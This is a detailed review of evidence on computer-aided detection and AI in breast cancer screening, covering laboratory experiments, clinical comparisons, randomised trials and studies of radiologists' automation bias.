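Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used the letter task again to test whether the harm from marks depends on how common targets are and on how the marks appear. In one experiment, the marks were present from the start, as in 2012. In another, participants had to click on part of the display to see the software's assessment of it. Both experiments included a condition with common targets and one with rare targets. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, gives the lower prevalence as 10%.

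Marks that were always visible made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, and this effect was larger when targets were rare. Targets are rare in screening, but most earlier tests of marks had used common ones. Marks that appeared on request did not make people more likely to miss unmarked targets.

The difference makes sense if marks impair search by directing where people look. A person who has to choose a region before seeing the software's result for it has already looked there. The marks cannot draw her away from the rest of the display, and an unmarked region does not suggest that the software found nothing there.

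However, the result does not establish that marks on request are better overall. Each experiment compared its marks with no marks, and Kunar points out that Drew and colleagues never compared the two displays directly. An aid that people seldom consult will have little effect, good or bad. Participants in Kunar's experiment asked for the marks on only 34% of trials, and Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, found that students with marks on request did no better than students with none.

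### Would experts do better?

None of the people in these experiments read mammograms for a living. Participants in the 2017 study practised only briefly, usually answered within a second or two, and put no patients at risk when they missed a cancer. Kunar and colleagues accept that extensive training might protect radiologists from being misled by marks. Experts also get more from their first overall impression of a mammogram, which might alert them to a cancer that the software has not marked.

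Kunar replies that experts and novices use the same basic visual and attentional processes when they search. Research on rare targets offers some support, as Caruso and colleagues' analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. But this evidence is indirect, because two groups can respond alike to rare targets and still differ in how much they trust a machine.

Evidence from trained people is more relevant. Kunar and colleagues (2017) describe a study by Zheng and colleagues (2004) in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses in areas that the software had not marked. Few radiologists took part, and 45 of the 110 images contained a mass, a far higher proportion than in screening. Kunar and colleagues also cite research in which experts, like novices, monitored automated systems less carefully once they relied on them.

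Marks affect where trained readers look, too. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that marks on CT scans of the bowel drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner, although the readers then took longer over the scans. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes breast screening research in which readers' gaze changed only when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Marks can still hurt a skilled searcher's performance, because someone who finds more targets unaided has more to lose. Suppose an expert finds 90% of targets unaided, and that marks lower her hit rate on unmarked targets by the same 25 points as in the 2012 experiment, to 65%. If she finds 97% of marked targets, the software must mark 78% of targets before it helps her, compared with 61% for the novices. Training would protect her only if it also made the 25-point drop smaller, which experiments on novices cannot test.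 Those experiments give good reason to expect some drop among experts, but little evidence of its size.

Marks also appear at different times in the laboratory and the clinic. In the 2012 and 2017 experiments, the marks were visible from the start. Kunar writes that the FDA requires American readers of mammograms to examine the image before they turn on CAD, so a mark cannot draw their attention during that first search. But expecting marks may still change how people search. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues that Kunar describes, people who knew that marks would follow covered less of the image on their first look than people who worked without software.

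## Has machine assistance improved breast screening in practice?

The FDA approved the first CAD software for mammograms in 1998, largely because it had done well on selected test cases. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in the United States. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015, CAD cost Americans more than $400 million a year.

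The software put up to four marks on an average examination, and radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer. Nobody yet knew whether women benefited from its use.

### Early evidence in favour of CAD

Freer and Ulissey (2001) studied 12,860 screening mammograms at a community breast centre. A radiologist read each mammogram and recorded a decision, then switched on the computer's marks and decided again. Radiologists found 41 cancers before they saw the marks and 8 more afterwards, a gain of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

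This design almost guarantees a gain, because the second look can add cancers to the first but cannot show whether the software made the first look worse. If the radiologists searched less thoroughly at first because they expected marks, as people did in Du-Crow's study, some of the 8 extra cancers were ones they would have found without the software. Any cancer they overlooked because they were relying on the software, and that the software also missed, would not appear in the results.

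In Britain, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the CADET II trial, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) tested whether CAD could replace one of them. They randomised about 31,000 women at three English centres, and most had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader using CAD. Among these women, two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

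That is a good result for a clinic short of radiologists. But the trial had no group in which one radiologist worked without CAD, so it cannot show how much the software contributed. American clinics usually had one reader already, so the important comparison for them was one radiologist with CAD against one without it.

### What happened in American clinics

Two large comparisons, published in 2007 and 2015, used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram registries to cancer registries.

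The 2007 comparison covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities started using CAD between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare those seven before and after the change. The 2015 comparison covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD.

| Measure | 2007: before CAD | 2007: after CAD | 2015: without CAD | 2015: with CAD |
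|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the seven clinics, the fall in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

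The kind of cancer detected may also have changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, and some cases would never become dangerous. Its share of detected cancers rose from 28% to 37% after the clinics adopted CAD. The software was good at marking calcifications, the small bright specks that often accompany DCIS.

Fenton and colleagues (2011) extended the analysis to about 1.6 million film mammograms. They again found lower specificity with CAD and no clear gain in sensitivity, and invasive cancers were no smaller or less advanced with CAD. In 2013, they used Medicare records and found more diagnoses of DCIS with CAD, no increase in invasive cancer, and more biopsies among women who did not have cancer. In CAD's favour, the invasive cancers were somewhat more often at an early stage.

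By the 2015 comparison, the extra false alarms had disappeared, but the software still had no benefit. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without it. They may have learned to ignore most of its marks. A reader study from around the same time, using digital mammograms, found that CAD did not affect radiologists' interpretations.

The most worrying result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. With CAD, they found about 5 cancers for each one they missed, compared with about 8.6 without it. The odds ratio compares these two numbers, and it was 0.53 after adjustment for differences between the patients. This does not mean that the radiologists found half as many cancers with CAD.

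The result's range of uncertainty runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true difference could be large or negligible. These radiologists read only about 46,000 mammograms without CAD, which would have included little more than 200 cancers. The researchers advised caution because this was one of several subgroups. Still, the result is what one would expect if radiologists relied on the software to find things.

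### Could something else explain the poor results?

Neither comparison was a randomised trial, and the women screened with CAD differed from the others. In the 2015 data, 83% of the examinations with CAD were of white women, against 49% of those without. The researchers adjusted for ethnicity, age and the time since the last mammogram, but they could not rule out that radiologists had reserved CAD for difficult cases, which would hide a benefit. This seems unlikely to have happened on a large scale, because six of the seven clinics in the 2007 comparison used CAD on every screening mammogram, and the median radiologist among the 107 used it on 93%.

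One weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that the seven clinics recalled unusually few women before they bought the software, so their recall rate might have risen towards the average anyway. But it rose past the average, to 13.2%, while clinics that never used CAD recalled 11.2%. The patients and radiologists at the seven clinics changed little over the period.

Radiologists might also have needed time to learn how to use the marks. In the 2007 comparison, the researchers excluded data from each clinic's first three months with CAD, and the loss of specificity became slightly larger. In the 2015 comparison, they excluded data from each radiologist's first year, and the results stayed the same.

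These checks don't rule out the objection that the software was old. The clinics in the 2007 study all used one product on film mammograms. The 2015 comparison covered newer software and digital images and still found no benefit, but its data end in 2009. Current systems are much more accurate. They use deep learning, in which software learns what a cancer looks like from large numbers of labelled images. CAD's record shows that good results on test cases may not carry over to clinics, but we can't tell from it how well a better system would do.

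### The Swedish randomised trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the best test of current software so far. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and gives results for the first 80,000 women.

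In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10, and radiologists were supposed to switch them on after finishing their own reading. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

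*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29%. They recalled 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, which is about 1.1 extra recalls per extra cancer, compared with an estimated 157 for old CAD. They also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

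Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it spares women harm later, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers in the AI group to 18% more. Before the trial began, the researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

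Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers did not clearly fall. Based on the rates, there were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. Sensitivity rose mostly because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, since only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval.

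Since the women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65. Most of the others were probably cancers that would otherwise have been found in a later screening round, or never. Earlier treatment may have helped the women whose cancers would have been found later, but women whose cancers would never have been found had treatment they did not need.

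The detailed results are fairly encouraging. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the overall increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of DCIS. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but the trial was too small to establish a difference of that size.

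### Results from Germany and the United States

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

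The researchers estimated that the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI than without it (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000) and that the recall rate was slightly lower. Both estimates depend heavily on statistical correction. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, and the raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000).

The correction was necessary because some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly for its better zoom function. This put too many healthy women in the AI group. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company that makes the software, changed their analysis plan after discovering the problem. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag. Their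 results held up in several alternative analyses, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of American clinics published in *Radiology* in July 2026. General radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, up from 3.76. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. Breast specialists' detection rate did not change significantly. With AI, the general radiologists did about as well as the specialists.

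*Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance to the Level*, a conference abstract by McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025), covers 577,742 examinations. It compares August to December 2022, when the clinics used the new system, with September 2021 to May 2022, when radiologists had only older, non-AI CAD. The study therefore doesn't directly compare the new system with unaided reading. It also has no data on interval cancers, so it can't show whether the radiologists missed fewer cancers.

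Axente (2026) writes in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* that the developer, DeepHealth, also reports a 21.6% higher detection rate in another study. But both studies draw on the same rollout, so they are not two independent confirmations.

Other programmes have had results in the same direction. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites Danish figures showing that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A British study called GEMINI found a 10% increase in detection, though it combined live use with simulations (O'Shea, 2026, *AI mammography tool boosts detection, cuts workload*). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, finds only one randomised trial that has shown an increase in detection and calls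 for a second in another health system.

Taken together, this evidence is much better than the evidence for CAD ever was. Screening programmes that use current AI in these ways probably find more cancers, though it is less clear that the marks are the reason.

### Sorting examinations or marking them?

An AI system can change screening without marking the images. It can determine which examinations get a second reader, which a radiologist reads first and which nobody reads. Most recent studies changed this sorting and the marks at the same time.

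| Study | How the AI sorted examinations | When radiologists saw marks | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One reader for scores 1–9, two for score 10 | After their own reading, for scores 8–10 | +29% |
| PRAIM | "Normal" tag on more than half | Only if they judged a highly suspicious examination normal | +18% |
| *Radiology*, July 2026 | Extra specialist review of suspicious examinations not recalled | During the reading | +33% for general radiologists, no significant change for specialists |

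In MASAI, sorting alone could have had a large effect, because it changed how often radiologists could expect to find a cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 examinations with a score of 10, and in more than one in four of those flagged as extra high risk. They found it in about one in 5,000 examinations that scored 1 to 7. People are less likely to miss a target when targets are common, as the experiments on prevalence showed, so a radiologist reading a list of high-scoring examinations should miss fewer cancers even with the marks switched off.

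Lång and colleagues intended this. They write that they wanted to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces, so that radiologists who knew the score would become more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk ones. The score is also an overlay, but it does not mark anything in the image.

Hernström and colleagues count final decisions, so their figures don't distinguish cancers a radiologist found on her own from those she noticed only after the marks came on. Examination scores don't separate these cases either, because nearly all the cancers were in examinations that had both a raised score and access to marks. Of the 244 cancers found in the AI group among the first 80,000 women, 238 had scores of 8 to 10.

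PRAIM comes closest to separating the two. In the AI group, radiologists found 204 cancers, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women, after the safety net prompted them to reconsider an examination. AI increased detection by an estimated 1.0 per 1,000 in total, so alerts with marks could account for most of the gain.

Eisemann and colleagues overstate their result when they say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Every examination had two readers, and for 59% of the women in the AI group only one of them used the AI viewer, so the other might have found the cancer anyway. A radiologist who knows that an alert will come may also read less carefully at first, which is the same problem as in Freer and Ulissey's study. The alert showed both that the AI's result differed from the radiologist's and the area it had marked. A plain message to look again, without the location, might have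 worked nearly as well.

The AI's effect in the American study is hard to isolate because a second person also read some of the examinations. If the AI flagged an examination as suspicious and the radiologist did not recall the woman, the system sent the images to a breast specialist for review. American mammograms usually have one reader, and adding a second finds more cancers even without AI. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 than single reading. The general radiologists' gain in the American study was 1.23 per 1,000. Some of that gain, possibly a good deal, must have come from the specialists' reviews, since the AI sent them the examinations most likely to contain a missed cancer. Hall adds that the radiologists knew about the review, which may have changed how many women they recalled themselves.

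ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, offers a rough contrast with MASAI because the radiologists who first read the images did not see the AI's output. The AI acted as an independent reader and sent examinations above a set score to a consensus meeting, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. When the AI replaced one of the two first readers, detection rose by about 4%, far less than in MASAI.

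Hernström and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the difference, that MASAI's radiologists could see the scores and marks, but they also point out that the studies used different software. A trial would show whether this explanation is right if it gave every radiologist the same sorted list and showed marks on only a random half of the examinations, but none of these studies did that.

Some programmes are moving towards using software to sort examinations so that radiologists read fewer of them. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, in which radiologists did not read low-risk examinations. This reduced their workload by about two-thirds. Detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. Radiologists cannot catch the software's errors in examinations they don't read,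 so this approach depends on the software rating few cancers as low-risk.

### What these studies cannot show

A detection rate counts the cancers that radiologists and software found together, so it does not show how often radiologists overruled the software when it was wrong. In the laboratory experiments, people found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones. A clinic cannot separate these two effects by counting cancers.

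Radiologists in the trials often disagreed with the software rather than copying it. In MASAI, they recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false positives. In PRAIM, the safety net showed 2,233 alerts and radiologists rejected 1,156 of them. Of the 1,077 alerts they accepted, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, so at least some of the rejected alerts may have been correct too. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show whether the radiologists were right to reject them.

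Lång and colleagues argue that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate stayed the same. That is reasonable evidence that false marks did not mislead radiologists, but it doesn't show whether automation bias led them to overlook cancers the AI missed, because overlooking a cancer doesn't affect the false positive rate.

AI misses are harder to count. In MASAI's first 80,000 women, radiologists found 6 cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. Calculating a catch rate would require knowing how many visible cancers those examinations contained and how many a pair of radiologists would have found without AI. The researchers did not run the software on the control group's mammograms, but they planned to store the images for later analysis, so a comparison with readings done without AI may still be possible.

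PRAIM's software scored examinations in both groups. Among examinations it classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations (0.13 per 1,000) in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) in the control group, where they could not see the AI's output while reading. The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with the "normal" tag making radiologists less likely to find cancers that the AI had missed. Radiologists who used the AI viewer also spent less time on tagged examinations, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert.

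But these are raw counts of 45 cancers in all, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, so the two groups may have had different numbers of cancers to find. Both groups referred about 5% of tagged examinations to a consensus meeting, so radiologists who saw the tag had not stopped questioning it.

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing mammograms that they already know the software gets wrong. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes one such test, in which radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed than radiologists who used it.

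## Do radiologists notice when the software is wrong?

To count the errors that radiologists catch, researchers need cases that the software gets wrong, and they were already collecting such cases in the CAD era. *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004) is the small study of unmarked masses that Kunar and colleagues cite. Cases that the software gets wrong may be hard for people too, so researchers also need radiologists to read the same cases without the software.

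### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

In a British trial published in 2004, 50 radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians judged 180 sets of mammograms twice, once with CAD marks and once without. All three groups read screening mammograms in Britain. On average, the marks changed neither the readers' sensitivity nor their specificity. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers responded to its failures.

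Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases, half of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked only healthy tissue in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with CAD and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers also gave the cases to 19 other readers without the marks, to find out whether the cases were simply difficult. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

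| Kind of case | Readers without CAD | Readers with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, false marks | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, no marks | 88% | 94% |

Both groups found the unmarked cancers difficult, but readers with CAD caught fewer than half as many. Six senior readers looked at these cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers caught 54% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 33% with it.

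A serious weakness of the comparison is that different people worked with and without CAD, and they were not randomly assigned. Readers with CAD did worse even on correctly marked cancers and better on healthy women, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. In the cases without marks, they recalled 6% of healthy women, compared with 12% for the other group. Being that much more reluctant would by itself lower the share of cancers they caught from 46% to about 31%. The actual figure was 21%, so reluctance probably explains more than half of the gap but not all of it.

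The missing marks could themselves have made readers more reluctant. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, one or two cancers and 6 to 11 healthy cases had no marks. An unmarked case therefore had between a one in 12 and a one in four chance of being cancer, so a reader could reasonably think cancer was unlikely. In the new set the chance was one in three, and the readers had no warning of the change. Only 10 of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Eight of them thought the new set contained no more cancers than the old ones, and five thought the marks had become more useful because fewer were distracting.

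Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. A reader might search the image less carefully, or she might notice something ambiguous and decide it must be harmless because the software had not marked it. In the second case, she would be using the software for diagnosis, although its makers intended it only to help people find abnormalities. The original trial offers some support for this. When readers working without CAD had been unsure about a healthy woman, they tended to move towards the correct decision, no recall, when they used it.

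Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* describes a study by Taplin and colleagues (2006) in which the same 19 radiologists read test mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. The set of 341 included 114 women who developed cancer within a year and 113 who developed it in the following year. For cancers that appeared within a year, overall sensitivity was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. Radiologists found 82.7% of the cancers that CAD marked when reading without it and 83.1% when reading with it, so correct marks hardly helped. For cancers it did not mark, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it.

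The 7-point drop is much smaller than Alberdi's 25-point drop, and it is probably the better guide to the effect of CAD because the same people read in both conditions. Without seeing any marks, radiologists found 83% of the cancers that the software could detect but only 37% of those it could not. Radiologists therefore have more trouble finding the cancers that the software misses, and would catch only about a third of these even if the marks did not influence their reading.

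### Did the best readers lose the most?

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial, which had found no average effect, to see whether CAD had helped some decisions and hindered others. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill, also without CAD, as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and one who never errs scores 1. They then estimated how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD's marks.

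The marks helped the 44 less skilled readers slightly on the 45 easier cancers, where sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 32 more correct recalls in almost 2,000 readings. They seemed to hinder the six most skilled readers on the 15 difficult cancers, where sensitivity fell by 14.5 points from about 40%, or roughly 13 fewer correct recalls in about 90 readings. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the difficult ones.

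This was an exploratory analysis, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the data. People who do best in one session also tend to do less well in another, with or without a machine. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but with six readers it is hard to be sure. They also found no significant effect when they analyzed cancers with and without correct marks separately, so they did not establish directly that missing marks caused the losses. The result does agree with the laboratory arithmetic, in which someone who finds more targets unaided has more detections to lose.

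### Correct marks that radiologists dismissed

Other studies of CAD seem to show the opposite problem, that radiologists paid too little attention to it. *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) describes a study by Cole and colleagues in which 14 radiologists read 300 cases using one CAD product and 15 read a different 300 using another. Half of the cases in each set were cancers. The radiologists recorded one judgement before they saw the CAD marks and another afterwards.

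The radiologists left their cancer rating unchanged in about 98% of cases after seeing the software's marks. Average sensitivity rose from 49% to 51% with one product and from 51% to 53% with the other, while specificity fell by one or two percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The first product could detect 75% of the cancers on its own. So for every 100 cancers, it detected at least 26 that the average radiologist had missed, and its marks led the radiologist to find about 2 of these. Eight of the 29 radiologists improved significantly, but they were not the less experienced ones.

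Radiologists dismissed correct marks in real screening as well. According to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*, a single reader with CAD recalled 160 of 201 women with cancer in the CADET II trial. Of the 41 women not recalled, CAD had correctly marked the tumour in 16. The researchers found no pattern in breast density, tumour size, or the number and size of the marks.

Radiologists can reasonably ignore the marks and still be swayed by their absence. Old CAD marked the images of most healthy women, so a mark was nearly worthless as evidence, while a clean image was quite informative. Suppose that software marks something in 90% of women with cancer and 70% of healthy women. A mark then multiplies the odds of cancer by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while an image with no marks divides them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. A sensible radiologist would therefore pay more attention to the absence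 of marks, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected.

By the same reasoning, false marks should be more persuasive when the software is more accurate. If it marks 90% of women with cancer and only 10% of healthy women, a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 and its absence divides them by 9. Radiologists would have good reason to follow the software whether or not it made a mark. Cole's radiologists had a further protection, because they had committed to a judgement before the software could mislead them.

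### When an apparently accurate AI gives wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a category on the BI-RADS scale, which doctors use to describe breast findings and decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The Radiological Society of North America describes the experiment in a press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

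Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for almost 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right, but for less than 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced, who had more than 15 years of practice on average, fell from 82% to 45.5%. The lower figures are catch rates, and they differ greatly between the two groups, even though the groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. A hospital that compared its radiologists while the AI was working well would therefore have little idea which of them depended on it.

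The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the advice, because nobody read the mammograms unaided. BI-RADS has several categories, and some radiologists would have chosen the wrong one anyway. The most experienced group also had only five radiologists. The ten correct suggestions at the start could have encouraged trust, though a real system that was usually right would do the same. The screen could also show a heatmap, which may have influenced the radiologists as well as the suggested category.

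In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the three sessions with AI, each image came with a label of "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers chose the labels themselves and made them wrong for four patients with cancer and eight without. In one of these three sessions, a box also outlined the suspicious area in images labelled "abnormal".

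On the four cancers that the AI called normal, radiologists missed the cancer 2.7% of the time without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% of the time with it. On the eight healthy patients it called abnormal, they recommended an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with it. Both increases are what one would expect if the radiologists believed the AI's labels. Across all 90 images, an "abnormal" label multiplied the odds of cancer by about 5 and a "normal" label divided them by about 9.

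The estimates are rough because each miss rate is based on 20 readings, after Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of the six radiologists, who had seen through the cover story. But the radiologists almost always acted on these cancers without the software, so it is hard to attribute the misses to the images.

Misses were lowest, at 20.7%, in the session with boxes, even though a cancer that the AI called normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these cancers. But the session with boxes always came last, and by then the radiologists had seen every X-ray three times, so familiarity could account for some of the improvement.

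The radiologists were also less likely to order an unnecessary scan when they believed the AI's result would be deleted from the patient's file (80.5%) than when they believed it would be kept (86.0%). Some of their apparent trust in the AI may be reluctance to have a disagreement on record.

### Experienced screeners and commercial software

Dratsch and Bernstein used invented advice, but Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real output from Lunit, a commercial AI system, and also tracked readers' eye movements. The 32-point difference in sensitivity that Hall reported comes from this study. Ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with it.

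The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on the images of 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the cancers it missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (10 of the 14 cancers) to 39% with it (5 or 6). On the healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% (3 of the 14 women correctly cleared) to 39% (5 or 6).

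With AI, readers caught 39% of the software's misses and 39% of its false marks. Although these rates were equal, the software had made readers much worse at catching one kind of error and better at catching the other, compared with unaided reading.

The improvement on false marks is puzzling, since marks ought to make readers more suspicious. It may have happened because the software displayed every region with a score of 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three false marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something in it as grounds for recall without AI, compared with two when they had AI. A reader who was already worried about that breast may have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. In that case she was agreeing with the AI's low estimate of the risk more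 than catching its error.

A simpler possibility is that readers recalled fewer women in the second round for some other reason. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, which is what happened. All the readers worked without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second reading. But the order of the rounds probably doesn't explain all of the 32-point loss, because the loss is large and a second look at the same images is more likely to help readers than hurt them.

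The test set also limits how well the percentages apply to a clinic. The AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, an error rate no screening programme would tolerate, and two-thirds of the women had cancer. Readers who noticed the poor advice would have started to ignore it, so they could catch even fewer errors with software they had learned to trust. They also had little experience of working with AI, and practice might make them better at judging when to rely on it.

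The eye tracker recorded only small changes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading. On images of healthy women with false marks, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the readers' visual search "contracted", and that this explains the missed cancers. That claim goes further than the data, because a fixation rate doesn't show where people looked. One fewer fixation might matter if it would have landed on the tumour, but many of the extra misses could equally have been decision failures, in which the reader saw the cancer but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

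### Looking longer at less of the breast

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), a larger eye-tracking study, gives a much more favourable picture of AI. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists read 150 examinations (75 with cancer) both with and without AI. The software was Transpara 2.1.0, according to Hall (2025). The table gives the averages.

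| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |

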